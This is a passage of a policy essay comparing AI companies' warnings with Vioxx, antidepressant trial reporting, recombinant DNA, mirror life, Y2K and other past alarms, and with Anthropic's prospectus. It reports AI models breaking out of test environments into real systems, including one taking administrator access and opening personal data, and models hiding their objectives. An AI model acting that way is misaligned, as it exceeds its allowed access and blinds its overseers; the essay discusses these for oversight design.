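Higgins suggests that every AI product should have a button for reporting unsafe results to both the company and an organisation modelled on the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. Users could report many everyday failures this way. But the best witnesses to loss of control are often employees who watch models during testing, as when models broke into real computer systems in 2026. The airplane-style testing that Amodei wants for AI would therefore need reporting rules that cover the tests.

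Those employees would need somewhere to report other than their managers. Applegate's memo became public only because of the lawsuits over the Paris crash. An AI engineer in his position should be able to go to a body that neither regulates the company nor competes with it, and be protected from dismissal and from agreements that forbid disclosure. Anonymity would be harder to provide than in aviation. NASA receives around 100,000 reports a year from a huge industry, but only a few companies train frontier models, so readers could often guess which company, and perhaps which team, a report came from.

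Companies would also have to count the same things. One might count every attempt by a model to leave its testing environment as an incident, while another counts only successful break-outs. They would also need to record how long their agents ran, because ten break-outs in a thousand hours are far more worrying than ten in a billion. Without common rules, the company that searches most thoroughly for incidents will appear to have the most dangerous models, and its competitors will learn to search less thoroughly.

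Finally, investigators would need a right of access to the logs of what a model did, the model itself, and the people who were running it. METR has investigated an AI incident, but as a private organisation it can't compel a company to hand over records, as aviation investigators can. People therefore usually have to trust an AI company's account of a break-out, which they don't have to do with an airline's account of a crash.

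## What drug companies said about side effects and about disease

Drug companies sell more when doctors think the diseases their products treat are serious and the side effects are mild, so they have reason to exaggerate the diseases and play down the side effects. An AI company may have both motives about the same danger, because it can sell protection against dangers that AI creates.

### Vioxx

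Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) in 1999. Older painkillers such as naproxen can cause fatal bleeding in the stomach, and Merck hoped that Vioxx would relieve arthritis without this risk. Its VIGOR trial gave 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis either Vioxx or naproxen. Serious stomach problems were about half as common with Vioxx.

Heart attacks, however, were more common with Vioxx than with naproxen. The article reporting the results in the New England Journal of Medicine in November 2000 said that they were "less common in the naproxen group", with a relative risk of 0.2, or about one-fifth the risk with Vioxx. *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (Berman, 2021) points out that the article gave the risk of stomach problems with Vioxx relative to naproxen, but reversed the comparison for heart attacks. Without the reversal,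 it would have shown that heart attacks were more than four times as common with Vioxx. The researchers suggested that naproxen protects the heart, but no placebo-controlled trial supported this. For Vioxx to be harmless to the heart, naproxen would have had to prevent at least three-quarters of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does.

The article also left out three heart attacks. It reported 17 among patients taking Vioxx, but the trial had recorded 20, compared with four among those taking naproxen. *Expression of Concern*, by the journal's editors (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), reported that at least two of the researchers had known about the other three more than four months before publication. Including them raises the relative risk only from 4.25 to 5, but none of the three patients had a medical reason to take aspirin for their heart. Omitting them made it easier to believe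 that Vioxx endangered only people who should have been on aspirin, which participants in the trial weren't allowed to take.

Merck replied that the three heart attacks came after a cut-off date it had set in advance, according to CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal. Setting a cut-off in advance normally keeps researchers from choosing a convenient moment to stop counting, but Merck stopped counting heart attacks about a month before it stopped counting stomach problems, which favoured Vioxx. In Merck's defence, it told the US medicines regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), about all 20 heart attacks in August 2000, as a timeline in CMAJ shows. The FDA published the full count in February 2001, so the editors of the journal that published the trial could have raised the alarm almost five years before they did.

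Merck was much less open with doctors and patients. Four weeks after it sent the FDA the full count, the figure skater Dorothy Hamill told a television audience that Vioxx had given her a new life. According to Berman, Merck had written the script. The Los Angeles Times' *Vioxx Risks Not Part of Sales Pitch, Files Reveal* reported that Merck also gave its sales staff a "Cardiovascular Card" to calm doctors who had heard about VIGOR. In September 2001 the FDA accused Merck of a campaign that "minimizes the potentially serious cardiovascular findings" of the trial (BioCentury's *FDA warns Merck on Vioxx promotion* (2001)).

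Merck was also testing Vioxx against Alzheimer's disease. *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) used documents and data from lawsuits to reconstruct what the company knew about deaths in these trials. In April 2001 a Merck statistician analysed two of the trials, including patients who had stopped taking their pills. In the Vioxx groups, 34 of 1,069 patients had died, compared with 12 of 1,078 in the placebo groups. Adjusted for age and sex, the death rate was about three times as high with Vioxx.

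That July, Merck sent the FDA a more reassuring count of 29 deaths among Vioxx patients and 17 among placebo patients. It apparently excluded many deaths that came well after a patient had stopped treatment. Such a count can miss someone who falls ill on a drug, stops taking it and dies a month later. When the FDA asked about the deaths in December, Merck called them "small numeric differences" that were most likely due to chance. Yet slides for an internal meeting in November had shown an excess so large that chance alone would produce it about once in 1,000 times. One trial ran for about two more years, during which 20 more Vioxx patients and 12 more placebo patients died. The FDA didn't get the fuller analysis until 2003. Kronmal had worked for a lawyer who was suing Merck, but the most damaging figures came from Merck itself.

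Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, after a trial to see if it prevented bowel growths. In *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*, Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) reported that 46 of 1,287 people on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of 1,299 on a placebo, a relative risk of 1.92. Since a placebo can't protect the heart, Merck could no longer attribute the difference to a benefit of the comparison treatment.

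Estimates of the total harm vary widely. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* says that Vioxx probably caused about 100,000 heart attacks in the United States. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* suggests as many as 1.3 million extra heart attacks and other serious events worldwide. Applying the bowel trial's excess of 16 events per 1,000 patients to all 80 million people who took the drug gives roughly the same number. Many of them probably took it for much less time than the trial's participants, so the figure may be far too high.

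In 2007 Merck paid $4.85 billion to settle about 50,000 lawsuits over Vioxx, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Merck will pay $950M to settle Vioxx investigation*. In 2011 Merck agreed to pay the government another $950 million. It pleaded guilty only to promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Pharmaceutical Company Merck Sharp & Dohme to Pay Nearly One Billion*. It settled the allegations about heart safety without admitting them.

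Documents from lawsuits can also mislead. Some showed Merck employees drafting articles and then recruiting academics as lead authors. But when a critic in The Rheumatologist looked up a doctor whose review article had come under suspicion, the only document naming the doctor was an unrelated grant request to a different company. Anyone who searches AI companies' emails for proof of hype should check the originals as carefully.

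### Missing trials and generous conclusions

Antidepressant trials give a better idea of how often drug companies misreport their results than Vioxx, a case that became famous because it ended badly. Companies must report all their main trials to the FDA to win approval for a new drug, so researchers can compare the full set with what doctors read in journals. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), by the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues, made this comparison for 74 trials of 12 drugs.

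| FDA's judgement of the trial | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 11 | 3 | 22 | 36 |
| All trials | 48 | 3 | 23 | 74 |

A doctor who read every published trial would have seen 51, of which 48 (94%) looked positive. The FDA judged only 38 of all 74 trials (51%) to be positive. The drugs still worked better than a placebo in the full data, but their effect looked 32% larger in the published trials. Turner's team couldn't tell whether companies had held back the bad results or journals had rejected them.

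In an update, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately published all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%, up from 11% for the older drugs). Six of the other eight were never published, and two appeared only in a combined article that made them look positive. The improvement is encouraging, but it is based on few trials and concerns the reporting of benefits rather than harms.

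Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) covers a much wider range of drugs and medical devices. It combines 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored studies with other studies.

| What the papers compared | Risk ratio for industry studies | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Results on benefits that favoured the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Results on harms that favoured the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
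| Conclusions that favoured the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Conclusions that agreed with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

Sponsored studies were 34% more likely than other studies to reach a favourable conclusion. The result for harms matters most for a comparison with AI warnings, but it comes from only four papers and is compatible with a large bias in either direction. Sponsored studies were generally no less rigorous by the usual checks, and they were more likely to keep patients and doctors from knowing who was getting which treatment.

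Cochrane examined reviews that combine many studies and found that those written by people with financial conflicts of interest were about twice as likely to reach favourable conclusions, although there was no sign that their results differed. This suggests that interpretations may be easier to distort than data, so it may help readers of an AI company's safety report to spend more time on what the tests measured than on the company's summary of them.

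### Selling the disease

In the 1970s Merck's chief executive, Henry Gadsden, said he had long dreamed of making drugs for healthy people, because Merck could then "sell to everyone". Ray Moynihan, Iona Heath and David Henry drew attention to this kind of ambition in a 2002 BMJ article on "disease mongering". *The Fight against Disease Mongering* (Moynihan and Henry, 2006) defined disease mongering as selling sickness in a way that "widens the boundaries of illness" and enlarges the market for treatment.

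For example, GlaxoSmithKline publicised restless legs syndrome, a compelling urge to move one's legs, before it won approval for a drug to treat it. Woloshin and Schwartz (2006), in *Giving Legs to Restless Legs*, examined the news coverage and argued that the media had helped make people think they were ill. They accept that some people have disabling symptoms and benefit from treatment. Many others have only mild or passing discomfort, and for them a drug may do more harm than good. The disease is real, but a company selling a drug for it has a motive to exaggerate how common and how severe it is.

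A company that sells AI to defend computer networks is in much the same position. It gains when customers fear attacks by AI, which was the point of Altman's joke about selling bomb shelters. The threat is real, since hackers have already used Anthropic's AI against about 30 organisations. But the company has reason to describe minor incidents as major ones, and to suggest that every business needs the strongest protection. It also has a conflict of interest that GlaxoSmithKline didn't have, because it may also make the models that attackers use.

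The comparison is weaker for a company that markets itself as the safe choice, as Anthropic does. Customers who worry that an AI agent will delete their files can buy a more reliable agent. But subscribing to Claude wouldn't protect them from a superintelligence, because a loss of control at another company would hurt Anthropic's customers as much as anyone else. Fear of extinction therefore creates little direct demand for a product. It may do more to promote the company itself as the treatment, by persuading people that careful developers must stay ahead of reckless ones.

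### Warnings written for lawyers

Fear of lawsuits gives drug companies a reason to add warnings about side effects that are trivial or may not exist. Diana Levine, an American musician, lost her lower arm after an injection of the anti-nausea drug Phenergan. The label warned of the danger, but a jury found the warning inadequate, and in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Supreme Court ruled that the FDA's approval of the label didn't protect the manufacturer.

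Suppose listing a doubtful side effect would cost a company $10,000 in lost sales, while omitting one that turns out to be real would cost it $100 million in lawsuits. On average, the company would then save money by listing any side effect with more than a one-in-10,000 chance of being real. A patient who reads the list learns almost nothing from a single entry, because the company would include it whether the evidence was strong or barely existed.

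Long lists of side effects may also scare people away from a useful medicine, and they can make a serious risk hard to notice among dozens of minor ones, such as headaches and rashes. Even a company that defensively lists every minor side effect might play down a risk that threatens its sales, as Merck did with heart attacks.

So when the law requires a company to disclose risks, as it does in Anthropic's prospectus, the mention of a danger is weak evidence that the company takes it seriously. Details are more useful, such as how often a side effect occurred with the drug and with a placebo. A specific new warning on an old label is also more useful, because the company has probably learned something. The FDA's "boxed warning", the most prominent kind, is informative too, because it can hurt sales and companies therefore have little reason to want one for a doubtful risk.

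### Remedies, and what exists for AI

Medicine's main remedies don't require anyone to guess a company's motives. The table compares them with the rules for AI models.

| Remedy | In medicine | For AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Registering a study before the results are known | A condition of publication in leading journals and, for many trials, a legal duty | No general duty |
| Giving regulators the underlying data | A condition of approval | Partial: European Union officials can demand access to the most capable models, but don't approve them before release |
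| Reporting harm after release | A duty for manufacturers, while many reports from doctors and patients are voluntary | Partial: the European Union requires reports of serious incidents involving the most capable models |

When researchers register a trial, they put on public record what they will measure and how before they start. Others can then notice if the trial is never published or its main measure changes. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* describes an early trial of a heart-rhythm drug in the 1980s that found nine deaths with the drug and one with a placebo, but nobody published it. Drugs of the same type probably went on to kill tens of thousands of Americans a year. A public record could also have settled whether Merck chose its cut-off dates in advance.

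Leading medical journals announced in 2004 that they would publish only registered trials, and the next year registrations rose by 73% in five months. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials in the United States. Turner and colleagues think such policies probably did much to improve the reporting of antidepressant trials, though lawsuits and bad publicity may also have helped. But enforcement is poor. The US government has left more than $5 billion in fines uncollected, and many journals still publish trials that researchers registered late or not at all.

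AI companies can usually run a safety test many times and decide afterwards which results to publish. Some announce in advance which dangerous abilities they will test for, but this is more like promising to check a drug for heart problems than registering a particular trial. Registering each test in advance would be especially useful for AI because it would keep companies from quietly dropping alarming results to look safe, or boring ones to make their models seem frighteningly powerful. But it would be harder to enforce than in medicine. A drug trial needs hundreds of patients and takes months or years, while an AI company can run a test privately in an afternoon and register it once it knows the result.

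Access to data helps only if regulators get enough of it and act on what they find. The FDA knew about all 20 heart attacks in VIGOR before the article came out, yet Vioxx stayed on sale for four more years. In the Alzheimer's trials, Merck chose to submit a count that hid much of the danger, which Kronmal found by analysing the raw files. No regulator has a set of AI test results as complete as the FDA's collection of antidepressant trials.

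Some drug trials also have an independent board that sees the results as they come in. The bowel trial's board recommended stopping the trial about two months early. The longer of the two Alzheimer's trials had no board, and Psaty and Kronmal believe one would have stopped it. An AI company could give outsiders a similar role while it trains and tests a model, before selling it.

Reporting after release catches side effects that trials miss, because millions of people use a drug that was tested on only thousands. But *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* cites an estimate that more than 90% of serious reactions go unreported. Heart attacks are especially easy to miss, since a doctor whose elderly patient has one will rarely suspect a painkiller. Reporting rules for AI will probably work best for unusual events, such as a model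 breaking into another company's computers. They would work much less well for a model that quietly put flaws into the code it wrote, because human programmers often make mistakes and few people would think to report another one.

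## Scientists and vendors who raised alarms about their own fields

Reactor builders, aircraft makers and drug companies mostly played down the dangers of their own products, but biologists have twice asked one another not to do promising research that they could have done themselves. Military officers, security companies and computer consultants have also raised alarms, though they could expect bigger budgets or more customers if people believed them.

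### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University combined bacterial DNA with DNA from a monkey virus that can cause cancer. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, worried that such molecules might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and spread. Berg couldn't be certain that his staff were safe, so he held off further experiments with the molecules, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

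In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signatories admitted that they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay worthwhile work.

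Researchers observed the moratorium everywhere, although many of them objected to it. David Baltimore, one of the signatories, set aside his own polio studies, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025). Two other signatories, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had commercial interests. In November 1974, during the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on a technique they had developed, and Boyer later helped found the biotechnology company Genentech. But a patent is worth little if people are afraid to use the technique it covers, so these interests gave them more reason to play down the danger than to exaggerate it.

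About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975 to decide whether to resume recombinant DNA experiments. Paul Berg, one of the organisers, noticed that they acknowledged the risks of other people's experiments but not their own, Quartz reported. They agreed to go ahead, with stricter precautions for experiments that seemed more dangerous. Official guidelines in 1976 required airlocks, protective clothing and exit showers for the riskiest work. For some experiments, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

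The scientists had hoped to show that they could regulate themselves, but their warning frightened people who had never heard of recombinant DNA. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted such research for three months after the mayor suggested that Harvard's biologists might create a monster. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the field, though none became law. Berg, who by then had hardly any time for research, called the experience "nightmarish and disastrous". James Watson, another signatory, turned completely against the moratorium and in 1978 wrote a piece called *Democratization of the Asilomar Folly*.

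Most biologists now think the fear of recombinant DNA was excessive. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, wrote that the people who had seen no risk were right, since researchers had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. Maxine Singer had helped organise the Asilomar meeting, so she and Berg were admitting that their own side had been wrong. The early precautions might have prevented some accidents, but no harm appeared after officials relaxed the rules, even when the experiments reached high-school classrooms.

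Anyone who thinks that AI researchers are sincere but mistaken can therefore point to Berg, who gave up work he cared about over a danger that turned out to be minimal. His warning was still reasonable, because in 1974 nobody had the evidence to rule the danger out. The mistake also did fairly little harm, since the moratorium lasted about seven months and the rules that replaced it included a procedure for loosening them.

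### Mirror life

Biologists raised a similar alarm about mirror bacteria in December 2024. In all known life, proteins are built from "left-handed" amino acids and DNA from "right-handed" nucleotides. In mirror bacteria, both would be reversed. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not detect mirror bacteria. McCarty and Moorhouse write in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* that a 300-page technical report concluded that mirror organisms could spread around the world, fatally infect people and drive vulnerable species to extinction.

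The scientists summarised their case in the journal Science (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been trying to make a mirror cell but changed course in 2023 after studying the risks, according to Common Dreams. "We should not be making mirror life," she said. She had no obvious way to profit from the warning, apart from the attention it brought her.

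Nobody has made a mirror organism since. Glickstein and colleagues (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, written for the research organisation RAND, think scientists might manage it in the next 10 to 30 years. Their guide isn't a fully independent check on the warning, because one of its authors, Matthew Nicotra, also signed the Science article. Some scientists are now pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions on the research, as Cara (2026) reported in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*

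*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that preventing mirror life is proving harder than the broad agreement among experts would suggest. Individual mirror-image molecules may be useful as medicines, so scientists have to decide how far towards a living cell they can safely go. If they prevent mirror life, nobody will find out whether it would have been as deadly as they feared.

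Adamala made a real sacrifice, but she gave up something that was probably at least a decade away from existing. An AI company that stopped training new models would soon start losing customers to competitors. Restraint by an AI company is therefore less likely than restraint by a biologist, and a stronger sign of sincerity.

### The missile gap and the "cyber bomb"

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave higher estimates of the Soviet force than the other services did. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 campaign for president. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, American intelligence agencies concluded that it had only 10 to 25 launchers for such missiles, which meant that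 the United States was ahead.

Kennedy may well have believed what he said, because the best evidence against it was secret. The Air Force officers may have been sincere too. But he and the officers wanted the United States to build more weapons, whereas Berg wanted biologists to stop. An AI company's warning is like theirs when it says that China will win the race unless American laboratories move faster. The warning is about someone else's technology, and it gives the company a reason to build more of its own.

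Brito and Watkins (2011), in *Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, accused American officials and companies of the same kind of exaggeration about cyberattacks, which they called "threat inflation". At a hearing the year before, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee had compared the potential effects of cyberattacks to those of weapons of mass destruction. Brito and Watkins drew parallels with the case for invading Iraq in 2003 and with an earlier scare over Soviet bombers, and complained that the public had no way to verify the threat. They saw a "cyber-industrial complex" emerging, in which companies that sold protection to the government might "drum up demand" for it. Drug companies similarly drum up demand when they publicise a disease they have a treatment for.

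Their paper came from the Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally favours free markets and is wary of government spending. *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argued that their conclusions were wrong.

Later events partly supported both sides. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the American and British governments blamed on the Russian military, spread around the world and did about $10 billion in damage. No cyberattack has killed people on the scale of a nuclear or biological weapon. So the threat was serious, but the most dramatic descriptions of it were inflated. Brito and Watkins could also have been right that the public had too little evidence in 2011, even if officials had good evidence they kept secret.

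### The Year 2000 problem

Early programmers stored years as two digits to save memory, so many computers would have read 2000 as 1900. Peter de Jager, a Canadian consultant, publicised the problem in 1993 and then lectured widely about it. Many other consultants and software companies earned money from repairs. Worldwide spending probably came to hundreds of billions of dollars. Almost nothing important failed on 1 January 2000.

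People still disagree about why the Y2K bug caused so few serious problems. Sceptics point out that some countries, such as Italy and South Korea, started repairs late or did relatively little and still had few problems, which suggests that much of the spending was unnecessary. Defenders of the repairs reply that these countries relied less on old software and benefited from fixes that international suppliers had made for all their customers. Programmers also found and fixed many real faults beforehand, and some of those they missed did harm. In northern England, more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome because a laboratory computer had miscalculated their ages.

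The quiet New Year is weak evidence for either side, because it would have been quiet whether the danger was small or the danger was great and the repairs worked. The countries that prepared less are more informative, since repairs less easily explain why they also had little trouble. Their experience suggests that the consultants were right about the fault but that some of them exaggerated its consequences.

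If AI companies spend heavily on safeguards and no catastrophe happens, the same argument may follow, with the companies crediting the safeguards and their critics saying there was never any danger. The Year 2000 problem was much easier to check in advance, though, because a programmer could set a computer's clock forward and see what broke. There is no comparable test for how an AI model's successors will behave.

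### How often alarms prove false

*The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013), published by the European Environment Agency, is the most systematic attempt to count false alarms. Hansen and Tickner searched for warnings about health and the environment that somebody had described as false or as a cause of excessive regulation, and found 88, many of them from a few books by critics of regulation. They compared each with the scientific evidence and counted it as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the warning and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the risk didn't exist.

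Only four cases passed. The table counts their verdicts on all 88.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Destruction of the ozone layer |
| The evidence is still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon, which also prevent botulism |
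| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The swine flu case began when 12 soldiers at an army base in New Jersey fell ill and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine before officials suspended the programme over a possible link to a rare neurological disease. By then they had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths. Although the epidemic never came, Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision was obviously wrong, given what scientists knew. But one member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, and the committee never properly discussed the idea.

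The count of four false alarms in 88 is too low because it includes only alarms that regulators acted on. The fear that the MMR vaccine causes autism was unfounded, but it wasn't counted because health agencies rightly ignored it. A critic writing for Cambridge Network objected that this definition keeps most cases from ever qualifying as false alarms. The share of false alarms depends heavily on the definition. Among just the 4 false alarms and the 28 real risks, one alarm in eight was false. If all 11 cases in which regulators never acted were also false, the share would be about a third, and if the 32 uncertain cases were false too, it would be almost two-thirds.

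None of these figures is a rate for alarms in general, because the list contains only warnings that somebody had already disputed. It leaves out dangers that everyone now accepts and scares that people forgot before any critic wrote about them. Most of the cases also involve scientists, officials or campaigners warning about products that other people sold, so they provide little evidence of how often a maker's own warning is false.

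The figures are even less useful for predictions of extinction, because nobody would be left to record one that came true. Every past prediction of human extinction has therefore failed or is still open, however large or small the danger was. Critics who dismiss AI warnings because the world has survived every earlier prediction of doom overlook this. Their argument is stronger against warnings of smaller disasters, because those leave survivors to record them.

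A warning can also identify a real danger but misjudge its size. Hansen and Tickner classify acid rain as a real risk because it damaged some sensitive forests, especially high-altitude spruce and fir, although most American forests showed no known harm. By that standard, the break-outs of July 2026 would already make warnings about losing control of AI "real", even if AI never came close to killing everyone.

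### Where the AI companies' warnings fit

| Warning | Who gave it | What it cost them | What they asked for | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Biologists who used the technique | Delayed research and years of controversy | A pause, then safety rules | No documented harm to public health |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Biologists, including one who was working towards it | Abandoned research | That nobody create it | Nobody has |
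| Missile gap, late 1950s | The Air Force and politicians | Little | More missiles | The gap didn't exist |
| Cyberattacks, around 2010 | Officials and security companies | Little | More spending on security | Costly attacks, but no mass deaths |
| Year 2000 problem, 1990s | Programmers and consultants | Little, and many earned money | Repairs | Few failures, for disputed reasons |
| Loss of control of AI, since 2015 | AI companies and their researchers | Disputed | Regulation and, in 2026, slower development | Break-outs during testing, while the larger danger remains unproven |

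Like the biologists, AI companies have asked for restraint in their own field, which neither the Air Force nor the security companies did. But they have kept selling, as the security companies did, and some of what they sell is protection against attacks by AI. Berg stopped his own experiments before he asked anyone else to stop, whereas Anthropic suggested a slowdown that depended on its competitors joining in.

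The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because Berg's moratorium was much easier to arrange. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six cases of self-governance that somewhat resemble AI, including the efforts of the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues in 1939, when scientists realised that an atomic bomb might be possible. Such efforts were more likely in small fields, when respected scientists supported them and the government seemed ready to step in. Berg had all of these advantages. The US government also paid for most recombinant DNA research, so it could withhold money from anyone who later broke its guidelines. Only a few companies build frontier AI, but investors and customers fund them, and mostly want them to go faster.

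## Whether AI companies act as their warnings imply

Frontier AI companies have kept building the technology they warn about, and Cal Newport thinks no decent company could do both. In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines Ford announcing that its F-150 pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while "less cautious" carmakers exist. He thinks Anthropic did much the same when it published a report on AI that might improve itself beyond human control.

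Newport argues that if the companies believe their products could wreck the economy or wipe out humanity, they should stop at once and use everything they have to stop the others. If they don't, then in his view they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

The second half of the dilemma is hard to dispute, but the first half is weaker. Even if stopping is right, a company's failure to stop doesn't show that it disbelieves the warning. One reader replied to Newport that fossil fuel companies knew in the 1970s that their business was dangerous and carried on. Companies often keep selling things they know are harmful, so the failure to stop may reflect their ethics more than their beliefs.

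### The argument from less careful rivals

The companies' main reply is that if they stopped, less careful rivals would take the lead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), a satirical list of risks for investors, reduces the argument about rivals to "Also, China", which it adds after saying that the company's noble mission would justify the collapse of civilisation.

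The reply does expose a flaw in the Ford comparison. Ford could prevent further fires by no longer making the truck, but if Anthropic stopped, OpenAI, Google and Chinese companies could still build a superintelligence, which would threaten Anthropic's staff as much as anyone. So whether Anthropic should stop depends on whether its presence makes a catastrophe more or less likely.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that the company reduces the danger from AI through what he calls a "race to the top", in which companies compete to act responsibly. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best if Anthropic is in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

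An example shows how these two effects compete. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 20% if a careless company leads and 10% if a careful one does. If the careful company quits, a careless one will lead, and the risk is 20%. If it stays and has an even chance of leading, the risk falls to 15%. But its presence may make everyone hurry. If this raises the risk by half whoever leads, to 30% and 15%, the overall risk becomes 22.5%, and the careful company should have quit. In this example, staying does more harm than good if the hurry it causes raises the risk by more than a third.

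Nobody has measured either effect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts the trade is a good one, because he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". He also points out that a company can set a good example from second place. Amodei agrees, though he thinks the example would then have less force.

The argument is also suspiciously convenient for people who want to build AI, as it was for Altman in 2015. Any company that believes its rivals are worse can use it, even the most reckless one. The argument could still be right, but a company's confidence in it is very weak evidence that it is.

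It also leaves out an option favored by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and described in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). The group wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then make a determined attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Development would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed set on racing regardless. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

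This suggests a fairer test than Newport's. A company that believed its warnings but thought stopping alone was useless would still tell investors the truth, slow down somewhat, and press governments for rules that applied to everyone. A company that didn't believe its warnings would do these things only if they were profitable.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file before it sells shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. American law requires a prospectus to include "risk factors", which are dangers that could hurt investors. Anthropic's risk factors fill 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared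 with 15,600 for Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

Anthropic warns in its S-1 risk factors that advanced AI without enough safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also doubts that any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover a catastrophe. Reactor companies told Congress much the same thing before it passed the Price-Anderson Act.

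Other passages are more specific. Four of Anthropic's models got into other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic's models also do a growing share of its research, including safety research, which a misaligned model could undermine. Anthropic says its ability to measure its models' alignment "may decline" because models have become better at concealing their objectives. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes a warning that flaws in one model could pass into its successors and compound, and another that Anthropic might notice a sharp acceleration only after it had happened.

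The State of AI argues that Anthropic had been able to discuss existential risk for five years with little consequence, and that legal liability changes this. That is only partly true, because Wang (2026) reports for Reuters that risk factors also shield companies from later claims. Anthropic's lawyers may have wanted the warning for the same defensive reasons that lead drug companies to list more side effects.

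Liability gives more weight to the reassuring parts. Anthropic told investors that it had found no evidence that the four models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. Saying so would be reckless if the company had evidence to the contrary.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down the danger "quite a lot". He says the company mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem, and understates how much it would sacrifice for safety. He thinks it wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible.

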